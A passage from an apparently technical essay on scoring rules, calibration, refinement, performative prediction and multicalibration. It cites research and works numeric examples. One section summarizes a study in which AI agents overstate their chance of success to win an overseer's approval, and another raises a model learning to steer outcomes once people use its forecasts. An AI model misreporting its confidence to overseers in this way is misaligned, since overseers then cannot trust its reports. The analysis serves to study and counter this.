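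The benefit of knowing more can outweigh the harm from miscalibration. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) describe a forecaster who correctly says 0% or 100% on 99% of days. On the remaining days, the forecaster says 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or the reverse. Every decision-maker does at least as well with these forecasts as with a calibrated 50% every day. Their Brier score is also much better, at 0.0025 against 0.25.

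Scores can also rank miscalibrated forecasters differently when the forecasters have the same information. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) compares two forecasts of a quantity that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One is too wide and the other is too narrow by the same factor. If the factor is 2, the wide forecast does better by 0.49 under the log score. The narrow one does better by 0.05 under the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores for every threshold the quantity might fall below. The two tie under the spherical score, which is also strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such differences can persist however much data we collect. Strict propriety guarantees that the true probability ranks first, but the ranking of the other forecasts depends on the score.

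### What the score forces

Let q(I) again be the probability of rain given a fixed set of information I. Someone who has I can use any forecast F based on it, randomized or not. Given I, the expected loss is L(q(I), F) = H(q(I)) + D(q(I), F). The forecaster can't change H(q(I)), and the divergence D(q(I), F) is zero only if F = q(I). So only q(I) minimizes the expected loss, and any coarser version has a higher one.

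The extra loss from any other forecast has two sources:

E[D(q(I), F)] = E[D(q(I), C)] + E[D(C, F)].

The term with q(I) and C is the grouping loss, which comes from giving one forecast to cases whose true probabilities differ. The other term is miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster can tell which kind of day it is, but garbles this into 60/40 forecasts and then exaggerates them to 90/10. The Brier score is 0.33, of which 0.16 comes from unavoidable uncertainty, 0.08 from grouping and 0.09 from miscalibration. A calibration test detects only the miscalibration.

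Waghmare and Ziegel state the result in both directions for any input X and outcome Y. If a score is strictly proper, the true distribution of Y given X is always the unique minimiser of the expected score. Conversely, if the true distribution is the unique minimiser for every such pair, the score is strictly proper, so no weaker kind of score gives this guarantee.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, prove that an honest forecaster's expected score improves when it has more information, unless the new information doesn't change its probabilities. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) calls this property information monotonicity. For an AI forecaster, the theorem applies separately to the whole input, the evidence the model has looked up, and what it represents internally. The model can also improve its expected score by looking up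 more evidence, though the theorem doesn't show that training will produce a model that does so.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the forecaster must optimize only its expected score. Second, it must be able to use any function of the information, because if it can't represent q(I), the best coarsening may depend on the score. Third, the result holds except possibly on a set of inputs with zero total probability among the scored cases. On inputs that do occur, the penalty is proportional to how often they occur. Saying 50% instead of 80% adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score if it happens every day, but only 0.00009 if it happens on one day in a thousand.

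### What the best forecast still hides

Merging cases doesn't worsen the expected score if they have the same probability. Suppose that half of the days with an 80% chance of rain have an approaching storm front and the other half have sea fog that tends to turn into drizzle. The honest forecast is 80% for both, so it doesn't reveal which one the forecaster saw. Tasche points out that the probability of an event is sufficient, in the statistical sense, for predicting that event, even though it is a single number and the evidence behind it may have many dimensions. But it isn't sufficient for predicting the wind, and someone planning to sail would want to know whether a front was approaching.

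The hidden evidence can matter even for rain if the reader has information of their own. Suppose the wind on the coast and the wind in the hills each blow from the east or the west, independently and with equal chances, and it rains exactly when they differ. The forecaster sees only the coastal wind, and the farmer sees only the wind in the hills. The forecaster's best report is 50% every day, with a Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster named the direction of the coastal wind, the farmer would know whether it would rain, but scoring the forecast gives the forecaster no reason to name it.

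A scoring rule evaluates only what the forecaster is asked to report. Banks, for example, often forecast the value at risk, a level that a portfolio's loss will exceed only with some small probability, such as 1%. Holzmann and Eulert construct a case in which a coin toss decides whether losses follow a narrow or a wide bell curve, but the value at risk is the same either way. The score for that single number is therefore the same whether or not the forecaster uses the result of the toss. A strictly proper score for the whole distribution is worse on average if the forecaster ignores it.

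Scoring events one at a time also fails to elicit how they are correlated. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% on Saturday and 50% on Sunday. The chance that both days are wet is 50% if they always have the same weather, but 25% if they are independent. In both cases, the best separate forecasts are 50% for each day, and their expected scores are the same. A farmer whose crop survives one wet day but not two needs to know whether the chance of two wet days is 50% or 25%.

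To elicit how the weather on two days is related, we have to score a single forecast over all four combinations of rain and no rain. If each day has a 50% chance of rain and the two days always match, an honest joint forecast has an expected log score of 0.693, while one that treats the days as independent gets 1.386, where lower is better. DeGroot and Fienberg found that a forecaster who is calibrated and refined over the full set of outcomes is also calibrated and refined over every grouping of them, but that one who is calibrated for "rain" and "no rain" may not be once "rain" is divided into finer outcomes. They also could not find a set of refinement conditions on yes-or-no questions that would guarantee refinement of the full forecast.

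## When does a stake in the reader's decision outweigh the score?

A forecaster that cares only about its expected score has one best report, its honest forecast, but the cover seller also earns a commission. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and rent a banquet hall if it is likely, and a forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. The forecaster's benefit jumps at the probability where the mayor changes plans, so a small change in the forecast near that probability can be worth a lot.

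Suppose the forecaster's payoff is v on each day the reader acts, minus α times the loss under a strictly proper score. The weight α sets how much the score counts in the payoff. Only the ratio of v to α affects what the forecaster does.

### Merging under a calibration check

The first case is a forecaster who must stay calibrated, as in the persuasion game. The condition and the numbers below follow from combining this payoff with results from the earlier sections.

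On days with a calibrated forecast of p, it rains with frequency p, so the expected loss is H(p). Let G(p) = −H(p) be the score's convex function, which is p² − p for the Brier score, and let s(p) be what the forecaster gains when the reader hears p. The average payoff on those days is

w(p) = αG(p) + s(p).

Full disclosure is best for every mix of true probabilities exactly when w is convex. Kamenica and Gentzkow's rule shows that convexity is sufficient. It is also necessary, because if w is not convex, there are two probabilities x and y, and some weighted average z of them, for which w(z) is higher than the same weighted average of w(x) and w(y). In a town where the true probability is always x or y, in proportions that match those weights, the forecaster does better by saying z every day than by disclosing which it is.

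For a smooth stake and the Brier score, this means s″(p) ≥ −2α everywhere. Suppose a platform earns c·p(1 − p) because users stay longer when the forecast leaves them uncertain. Then s″ = −2c, and the platform discloses everything as long as c is below α. When c is above α, w is concave and the platform does best to give the same forecast every day.

A stake that jumps when the reader starts to act fails the condition for every finite α. Suppose the reader acts at a forecast of t or more, and the true chance is t − d on half of the days and t + d on the rest. With honest forecasts, the reader acts on half of the days. If the forecaster always says t, the reader acts every day, which gains the forecaster an extra v/2 on average but worsens its Brier score by d². The forecaster therefore gains overall from merging the two forecasts if v > 2αd², which is true for any finite α when d is small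 enough.

If the reader acts at 50%, the forecaster's payoff in the 20/80 town is v/2 − 0.16α for reporting honestly and v − 0.25α for saying 50% every day. The table shows, for three towns, when the forecaster does better by saying 50% every day, and when it does better by saying 50% only on the low days and reporting the high days honestly.

| True chances | Always saying 50% pays if | Saying 50% on low days only pays if |
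|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | v > 0.18α | v > 0.09α |
| 40% and 60% | v > 0.02α | v > 0.01α |
| 49% and 51% | v > 0.0002α | v > 0.0001α |

A small stake can erase only the distinctions that matter least to the farmer. If cover costs 50 and rain costs 100, merging the 49% and 51% days costs the farmer 0.5 a day, while merging the 20% and 80% days costs 15 a day. But increasing α, the weight on the score, adds protection slowly, since making α a hundred times larger makes the largest d that the forecaster will merge only ten times smaller.

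### Misreporting is cheaper than merging

The last column of the table describes a forecaster whose calibration nobody checks and a reader who takes each forecast at face value. In the 20/80 town, the farmer already buys on 80% days, so the forecaster has no reason to misreport them. Saying 50% on a 20% day worsens the forecaster's expected score by 0.09α and earns it v. Merging requires twice the stake because a calibrated forecaster must also lower the forecast on 80% days, which worsens the score without selling more cover.

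So when the forecaster faces only a score, a smaller stake is enough to make it miscalibrate its reports than to make it coarsen them. If v is 0.12α, the forecaster misreports when nobody checks calibration and tells the truth when somebody does. If v is 0.25α, it misreports without the check and reports a constant 50% with it. At that stake the farmer buys every day with or without the check, but relabelling can undo the misreports and not the constant 50%.

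For some stakes, the calibration check is enough to restore honesty. Suppose the commission is v·p, proportional to the forecast p. A calibrated forecaster's average forecast must equal the overall frequency of rain, so its average commission is fixed and it can gain only by improving its score. Without the check, the best report under the Brier score is the true probability plus v/(2α), so a v of 0.1α raises every forecast by five percentage points.

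*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) applies a model of this kind to the oversight of AI agents. An agent reports its probability of success, receives a strictly proper score and gains something if its overseer lets it act. In the paper's running example, the overseer wants to approve agents with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 times the weight on the Brier score. If the overseer approved every report of 40% or more, agents with true chances between 10% and 40% would all report 40%, because an agent gains more from approval than it loses in score when it overstates its chance by less than √0.09 = 0.3.

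Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the overseer can offset this by raising the bar to 70%. Agents between 40% and 70% then say 70%, while agents below 40% don't exaggerate because they would lose more on the score than they would gain from approval. The overseer approves exactly the right agents, and the bar it needs doesn't depend on how common each kind of agent is. But the overseer must know the ratio of the stake to the weight on the score. Under the Brier score, no such bar exists if the ratio is above 0.36, the squared distance from 40% to 100%.

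The adjustment helps only with the decision to approve. Someone who wants the probabilities for another purpose sees 70% for every case from 40% to 70%, and relabelling can't separate those cases. With more than two kinds of case, misreporting can therefore reduce refinement as well as calibration.

Boutilier proves that honesty is optimal exactly when the forecaster's payment is a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. For the cover seller, this means charging v for every cover sold. An error in estimating v leaves a smaller stake u, and under the Brier score the forecaster will shift a forecast by up to √(|u|/α). An error of 0.01α still allows a shift of ten percentage points. Boutilier derives general bounds of this kind and points out that the misreports cluster around the reader's thresholds, where the reader is nearly indifferent anyway. Keeping the thresholds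 secret weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it.

### What if only miscalibration is costly?

A strictly proper score penalizes both miscalibration and merging. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) studies a platform that is penalized only for miscalibration, for example through damage to its reputation. The platform recommends products to a customer who sees the forecast but not the algorithm behind it. The penalty is λ times the average distance between the probabilities the platform claims and the true frequencies.

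In one of their examples, a quarter of the products are good and the customer is willing to buy at a 50% chance or better. If λ is zero, the customer ignores the platform and buys nothing. If λ is large, the platform says 50% for all the good products and a third of the bad ones, and 0% for the rest. It sells half of its products this way, whereas full disclosure would sell a quarter. So a heavy penalty for miscalibration leads to the persuasion outcome rather than full disclosure. With a strictly proper score, by contrast, a large enough α makes disclosure optimal for any fixed list of true probabilities that doesn't include ones arbitrarily close to the reader's threshold.

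The penalty also benefits the platform. If distance is measured by the absolute difference in probability, then in the platform's best equilibrium the customer buys after only half of the 50% forecasts at λ = 1, but after all of them at λ = 2. The platform's sales double, while the customer gains nothing because they are indifferent at 50%. Guo and Shmaya conclude that a penalty for miscalibration can replace a binding commitment, as the calibration test did in the forecasting game. They argue that the results also hold for a platform with only partial information about its products.

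The best equilibrium in that example is calibrated because even a tiny error brings a penalty proportional to its size. The Kullback–Leibler divergence behind the log score, however, is almost flat around zero. A platform that said 50% could extend the claim to slightly more products with almost no penalty, so the customer could not trust the number. Guo and Shmaya find an equilibrium in which the platform overstates the chance instead. At λ = 1 it says about 82% for products whose true chance is 50%, and the customer buys only on hearing that number. At λ = 5 the claim falls to about 59%. The Brier score's squared gap is also flat around zero, so it too barely penalizes small errors.

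Guo and Shmaya also checked a real forecast. The property site Redfin defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 hot homes they tracked in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018, 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. Redfin's claim was clearly too high, as the theory predicts for a platform that benefits from sales, but an honest mistake in the algorithm would produce the same result.

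### Forecasts that change the event

Unlike rain, a bank run can depend on the forecast. If a newspaper announces that a run is likely, more customers will withdraw their money. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines f(p) as the probability of the event once the forecaster has announced p. It counts a forecast as honest if p = f(p), meaning that the forecast is still right after everyone has heard it.

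For example, suppose the chance of a run is 22.5% if the newspaper says 0%, and rises by a quarter of a point for every point in the forecast, so f(p) = 0.225 + 0.25p. The only honest forecast is 30%. Its expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the newspaper says 20% instead, the chance of a run is 27.5%, and the expected score is

(0.20 − 0.275)² + 0.275 × 0.725 = 0.205.

This is the best score available, although the forecast is 7.5 points too low. The forecaster gives up some accuracy to make the run less likely and therefore easier to predict. In the ordinary theory the forecaster can't change H(q), but here the announcement changes it. Putting more weight on the score doesn't help, because the score itself creates the incentive to forecast too low, and that incentive grows with the weight.

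Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper score avoids the problem. For any such score and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response f under which that probability is the only honest forecast but some other forecast has a better expected score. Their construction works even when the event's probability moves by less than one point for each point the forecast moves. They also show that if a smooth f is drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it assigns some outcome a probability of exactly zero.

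The error is small when the forecast has little influence. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, their bound on the error, the gap between p and f(p), is the steepest slope of f times the distance between the forecast and 50%. In the bank example, the bound is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, which equals the actual error. If changing the forecast by one percentage point changed the chance of a run by only 0.02 percentage points, the error could not exceed one percentage point.

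A different strictly proper score can reduce the error further, but only for events with two outcomes. For any limit on the slope of f, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a score that keeps the best forecast as close to honest as we like. However, the penalty for a given misreport must then vary across the range of probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A model trained on such a score could learn to report more accurately near 67% than near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given limit on its slope.

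They also simulated events with five outcomes under the quadratic score (equivalent to the Brier score), using randomly chosen linear responses to the forecast. Over 948 runs, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it brought about was 0.10. The random responses gave the forecaster a lot of influence, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate its size for real forecasts.

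Even an honest forecaster might have to choose between forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so a forecaster who cares only about the score has no reason to prefer the one that makes the bank likely to survive.

### Making forecasters compete

A natural response is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the reader might take. If a forecast affects the event only through the reader's action, the probability given that action no longer depends on the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this guarantees a correct forecast exists, but ordinary proper scores may still not reward it.

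*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right, because any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, and at that forecast the hospital doesn't provide the extra care.

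Now suppose the hospital asks for two forecasts, one for if the patient gets extra care and one for if not, and chooses the action that looks better. An honest forecaster reports 20% with care and 90% without. The hospital provides the care, and the expected Brier score is 0.16. A forecaster that reports 95% with care and 90% without leads the hospital to withhold care. The hospital then never tests the false 95% forecast and scores only the accurate 90% one, for a better expected score of 0.09.

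Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and score each one relative to the average of the others' scores. Making the outcome more predictable then helps every forecaster equally, so nobody gains from it. For each action, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast, and it then takes the action that looks best. If both forecasters claim that the risk with care is 95%, one of them does better by switching to the honest 20%. The hospital then provides the care, and the expected Brier scores are 0.16 for the honest forecaster and 0.72 for the other.

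Hudson proves that under this scheme universal honesty is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the reader takes the best action and receives honest forecasts about it. Forecasts about actions the reader doesn't take may still be wrong. Hudson also shows that, among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can work.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. When training used an ordinary score and accounted for how the forecasts affected the decision, the networks' accuracy across all actions first improved and then fell sharply. Zero-sum training kept improving both this accuracy and the decision-maker's results. The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, but the method still worked in one version of the experiment where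 the competing forecasts differed slightly.

Competition cancels only the incentive that comes from the score. Suppose two forecasters each earn v when the farmer buys, and both report 50% on a day when the true probability is 20%. One who switches to an honest 20% gains 0.09α relative to the other. If a single dissenting forecast would stop the sale, switching would also lose that forecaster v, so neither will switch when v > 0.09α. The threshold is the same for one forecaster acting alone.

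Boeken and colleagues propose a different repair, which removes H from the score and penalizes only the divergence between the forecast and the probability it brings about. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the scorer can estimate this divergence without bias from two or more outcomes with the same action and forecast. But the repair can bring coarsening back, because H is the part of the score that penalizes merging. If the scorer pools days simply because they have the same forecast, the divergence measures only miscalibration, and the constant 50% forecaster in the town receives no penalty.

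### Why past events are safer to score

A forecaster has no incentive to influence an event that is already over. The outcome is the same whatever the forecaster says, so f is constant, its slope and the bound on the error are both zero, and the ordinary theorem applies again. A forecast made only for scoring also can't earn a commission, because nobody acts on it.

The event doesn't have to be in the past if training treats its probability as fixed at each step. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. In the bank example, a starting forecast of 50% leads to runs 35% of the time. Retraining on those outcomes gives a forecast of 35%, which leads to runs 31.25% of the time. Further rounds approach the honest forecast of 30%. In Hudson's experiments, training that ignored the effect of forecasts on decisions also reduced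 manipulation the networks had already learned, though more slowly than competition between two differing forecasts did.

Scoring a model on past events removes the reward for influencing outcomes, but only while the scoring lasts. Hudson warns that a model trained entirely on historical data might still generalise to influencing outcomes once people use its forecasts. Whether training would give a model a stake in the reader's decision is a separate question from what the score rewards.

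## What does a model of limited capacity learn instead?

Only the true probability minimizes the expected value of a strictly proper score, but a model can report that probability only if it can compute it. Every trained model has limited capacity, meaning it can represent or learn only some forecasting functions. If none of them gives the true probability, the model has to make some error, and which error has the lowest expected penalty can depend on the scoring rule.

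### Two forecasts for three kinds of day

Suppose another town has three equally common kinds of day, with a 1%, 20% or 50% chance of rain, and a model can give only two different forecasts. A decision tree with a single yes-or-no split has this limit, because it gives one forecast per branch. The model must give two kinds of day the same forecast, and the best one is the average of their chances of rain. The table shows how much merging each pair adds to the expected score, compared with honest forecasts for all three.

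| Days merged | Forecasts | Added Brier score | Added log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 20% | 10.5% and 50% | 0.006 | 0.038 |
| 20% and 50% | 1% and 35% | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| 1% and 50% | 20% and 25.5% | 0.040 | 0.129 |

Under the Brier score, the best model merges the 1% and 20% days, which are closest together. Under the log score, it merges the 20% and 50% days. The results differ because the Brier score's entropy curve has the same curvature everywhere, while the log score's has a curvature of about 10.6 at 10.5% but only 4.4 at 35%. Merging the 1% and 20% days therefore worsens the log score slightly more than merging the 20% and 50% days, even though the gap is 19 points rather than 30.

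Neither of these models is a garbling of the other, and each suits different farmers. If rain costs 100 and cover costs 10, forecasts of 1% and 35% give an average cost of 7 a day, compared with 10 for forecasts of 10.5% and 50%. If cover costs 30, the second pair is better, with an average cost of 17 a day compared with 20.3 for the first.

Training may also fail to find the better merger. One simple procedure assigns each kind of day to the forecast that fits it best, resets each forecast to the average probability of its days, and repeats. If it starts from 1% and 35% under the Brier score, it stays there, because the 20% days are closer to the 35% forecast (a divergence of 0.0225) than to the 1% forecast (0.0361). Under the log score, it can get stuck at 10.5% and 50% in the same way.

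A small stake in sales can also change the choice. Suppose the forecaster earns v for each cover sold at a price of 30, and its Brier score has weight α. The farmer buys on one day in three with forecasts of 10.5% and 50%, and on two days in three with forecasts of 1% and 35%. Switching to the second pair raises the weighted Brier penalty by 0.009α a day and earns v/3, so a calibrated forecaster switches if v is above 0.027α. For a model with room for three forecasts, the merger used in the second pair would raise the penalty by 0.015α a day. The increase is smaller for the limited model because it has to merge something anyway.

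The two mergers' log scores differ by only 0.005. A calibrated forecaster that gained v whenever the farmer went without cover would switch from forecasting 1% and 35% to forecasting 10.5% and 50% if v were above 0.014α. Both pairs of forecasts are calibrated, and an honest model would learn one or the other depending on which standard score was used, so the merger alone doesn't show that a forecaster has a stake in the farmer's decision.

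Limiting the number of forecasts is also a weak safeguard against steering. In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, Aybas and Turkel (2020) prove that when a sender can use only k different messages, adding one more raises the sender's best payoff by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). A sender with 21 messages could therefore gain at most 10% from a 22nd.

### When is a limited model calibrated?

The two-forecast model is calibrated, but not every model trained on a proper score is. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, claims that logistic regression returns well-calibrated predictions because it directly optimizes the log score. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample.

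Logistic regression forecasts 1/(1 + e^−(wx + b)), where x is the input and training sets w and b. In the example, half of the cases are events, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3, and half are non-events, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The true probability is therefore 0% when x is below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. The log score is best when b = 0 and w is about 1.45. The forecast at x = 0.5 is then 67%, although the true probability is 50%. Near x = 1 the forecast is about 81%, which is too high just below that point and too low just above it.

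With w = 0 the model would be calibrated, forecasting 50% for every case, but its log score would be 0.693, which is worse than the 0.424 it gets after training. Training moves away from the calibrated forecast because the uncalibrated one is far more refined. The trained model's forecast rises steadily with x, so each forecast corresponds to a single x. Someone with a long record of forecasts and outcomes could therefore replace each forecast with the true probability and reach 0.347. Limited capacity makes this model miscalibrated, rather than less refined like the two-forecast model.

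The two models differ in whether they can relabel their own forecasts. A decision tree can assign any number to a branch, but logistic regression can't turn its smooth curve into steps. Błasiok and colleagues show that, under a strictly proper score, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling would improve its expected score. Perfect calibration means that each number matches how often the event happens when the forecaster gives that number. A calibrated forecaster can still be far from the best possible one.

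A neural network can't represent every relabelling, but it can represent smooth ones. For the Brier score, Błasiok and colleagues define the post-processing gap as the largest improvement available from moving each forecast p to p + η(p), where η changes by at most one point for each point of p. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, which is the largest value of E[(Y − p)η(p)] over all such η between −1 and 1. They prove that

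(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

For example, the person with the poor barometer who says 90/10 instead of 60/40 has a smooth calibration error of 0.12. Relabelling improves the Brier score by 0.09, which lies between the square of that error (0.0144) and twice the error (0.24). A similar result holds for the log score if the relabelling acts on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which most networks compute just before the forecast.

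This helps explain why many large networks are calibrated without being trained for it. A smooth relabelling takes only a few extra layers, so a well-trained deep network should already include any that would help. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this for training that minimizes the Brier score plus a penalty of λ per unit of complexity. If a relabelling adds at most one unit, the smooth calibration error of the best model is at most √λ. Their argument about ordinary training by gradient descent is informal. It also concerns the loss on new cases rather than on the training data, which may be why an earlier generation of image classifiers, trained to fit small datasets perfectly, was poorly calibrated.

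### Relabelling can't restore a lost distinction

Relabelling can't separate the 1% days from the 20% days once both have a forecast of 10.5%, just as it couldn't recover the 80% and 20% days from the 60/40 forecasts. It can also lose distinctions, but Berta and colleagues prove that it loses none if it keeps different forecasts different.

So a forecaster can have a post-processing gap of zero however coarse its forecasts are. The gap is zero for the constant 50% forecaster and the 60/40 forecaster in the original town, and for the model that merges the wrong pair in the three-day town. Training that removes every gain from relabelling ensures calibration but not refinement.

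A small language model can answer far fewer questions correctly than a large one and still be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the relabelling result to models that answer questions in free text. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. In over 650 evaluations, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all those trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered directly. Their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

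The result depends on how well the model can predict its own answer. To lower its confidence in an answer, a model must adjust its probabilities from the first word onwards, so it needs to estimate at the start how likely it is to reach that answer. On mathematics problems, the same models became miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step, because they couldn't predict their final answer before working it out.

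### Checking calibration within groups

A stronger condition than calibration does limit coarsening. Multicalibration requires the forecasts to be right on average within many overlapping groups of cases, and not only among cases with the same forecast. Formally, let C be a set of auditors, which are functions c(x, p) between −1 and 1 that depend on the input x and the forecast p. A forecaster is multicalibrated with tolerance γ if

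|E[c(x, p)(Y − p)]| ≤ γ for every c in C.

The constant forecaster in the original town passes an ordinary calibration test but fails this one. For an auditor c that equals 1 on 80% days and −1 on 20% days, the average of c × (outcome − forecast) is (1/2)(0.3) + (1/2)(0.3) = 0.3. Adding 0.3 × c to the forecast changes it from 50% to 80% on the 80% days and to 20% on the 20% days, which improves the Brier score by 0.3² = 0.09. In general, if the average for an auditor c is β, adding βc to the forecast and cutting off the result at 0 and 1 improves the Brier score by at least β².

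*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration as a protection against discrimination. It proves that for any collection of large groups, there is a multicalibrated forecaster only slightly more complex than a description of the groups. So the capacity required depends on the groups we check, not on how complicated the true probability is. But minimizing a score may not find this forecaster, as the logistic regression example shows for plain calibration.

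*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that minimizing loss usually makes a neural network multicalibrated. Let the auditors be all networks with k nodes, and let the forecaster be a network with n nodes whose Brier score is within ε of the best for that size. For any α between 0 and 1 (not the weight on the score), the forecaster is multicalibrated with tolerance √(α + ε) for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n.

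The proof uses the repair step, in which a network adds k + 2 nodes to include a k-node auditor's correction. If the tolerance is exceeded, this correction improves the score by more than α + ε, so the best network with k + 2 extra nodes must be better than the best one of the current size, n, by more than α. This can't happen often, because the best score never gets worse as networks grow and always lies between 0 and 1. Among sizes with the same remainder when divided by k + 2, it can happen at most 1/α times, and there are k + 2 possible remainders.

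At all the other sizes, no add-on of k + 2 nodes can improve the score by more than α + ε. This guarantees a degree of refinement. If a small network can tell two groups of cases apart, and separating them would improve the score enough, then a large network trained close to its optimum can't have merged them. The auditor takes the forecast as well as the input, so it can pick out, for example, the 80% days among those with a forecast of 50%. The two-forecast model in the three-day town is comparable to one of the exceptions, since allowing it a third forecast would improve its Brier score by 0.006.

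Multicalibration also makes the choice of score less important. Błasiok and colleagues cite a result that a multicalibrated forecaster is an "omnipredictor". For every convex loss that doesn't change too steeply, such a forecaster's predictions can be processed to do about as well as any model in a benchmark class built from the auditors. This resembles Blackwell's comparison of sources, except that the forecaster is compared only with simple models.

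However, the guarantee still allows a multicalibrated network to have a much worse Brier score than the true probability, if the distinctions it misses are too complex for the auditors. Suppose it rains exactly when a majority of 101 on-off sensors are on, and a model can read only 100 of them. Błasiok and colleagues' lower bound implies that whatever the model forecasts, its errors remain correlated with the unread sensor, by more than 0.03 on average. The same is true of every model that reads fewer sensors, so every size up to 100 in this family is an exception.

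For auditors with 100 nodes and a tolerance of 0.01, the theorem also allows about a million exceptional sizes. Even at that tolerance, the average forecast for a group containing 10% of cases could be wrong by ten percentage points, and the guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. A forecaster could therefore fail to distinguish a rare kind of case from others without violating the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that training gets close to the best network of its size, and Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that ordinary training automatically gives multicalibration.

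Experiments give mixed results on whether training a model to minimize a loss is enough to make it multicalibrated. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran about 40,000 experiments on eight datasets with ten models, ranging from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. Models that were calibrated without any correction also tended to be relatively multicalibrated. But *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that minimizing a loss once often failed to produce multicalibration, and that a second stage of training with decision trees reliably fixed this. Researchers choose the groups in such tests in advance, so a good result doesn't rule out that the model blurs distinctions between other groups.

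### Refinement and calibration peak at different times

Training also limits what a model learns, because it has to stop at some point. Developers usually stop when the score on held-out cases is best, although refinement and calibration may each peak at another time. A deep network typically learns to separate its training cases almost perfectly and then makes its forecasts more and more extreme. It becomes overconfident on new cases, while its ability to tell them apart may still be improving.

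Berta and colleagues look for the point in training where refinement loss is lowest. After each pass through the data, they recalibrate the model and use its new score as an estimate of refinement loss. For neural networks they recalibrate with temperature scaling, which for a yes-or-no event multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by the same constant. Multiplying by 0.185, for example, turns forecasts of 90% and 10% into 60% and 40%.

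They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and WideResNet, ten times each on three standard sets of images. The table gives the average log score on new images, with temperature scaling in both columns.

| Classifier and images | Stopped at best log score | Stopped at best refinement |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 |
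| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The improvements are at most about 4%. Accuracy hardly changes. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it is 73.2% in the first column and 73.0% in the second, so the gain there comes from more informative probabilities, not more correct labels. Berta and colleagues also tested three methods on 196 tabular datasets. Stopping at the best refinement helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, but the results on smaller ones were noisy.

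The same separation appears in logistic regression on two classes whose inputs follow bell curves, a case simple enough for Berta and colleagues to analyse exactly. Refinement depends only on the direction of the model's weights, which determines how well it separates the classes. Calibration also depends on their length, which determines how extreme the forecasts are. Training adjusts both at once, and the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights) that gives the best direction generally doesn't give the right length. Tuning for refinement and rescaling afterwards improves the log score by 2% in one example and by up to 25% in other settings. As the penalty falls, calibration tends to reach its best first when most inputs are about equally informative, while refinement tends to do so when only a few are.

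A developer who picks the version with the best total score may therefore lose distinctions that a later version would have made. This is consistent with the theorem about strictly proper scores, because the true probability would still score best on both parts. But among the forecasts the model can reach, the one with the best total score doesn't have to be the most refined.

The repair stage can cause blurring too. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, explains that developers usually have few cases left for this stage and so must use simple functions. Temperature scaling keeps different forecasts different, but a method that sorts forecasts into bins and gives each bin one number can erase the distinctions within a bin. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) describes a method that builds recalibration into training and needs no held-out cases for it. *Enhancing Deep Neural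 Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) also presents a way to train for refinement and calibration together, but it uses "refinement" more narrowly, to mean how well a classifier's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes.

### Information that takes computation to use

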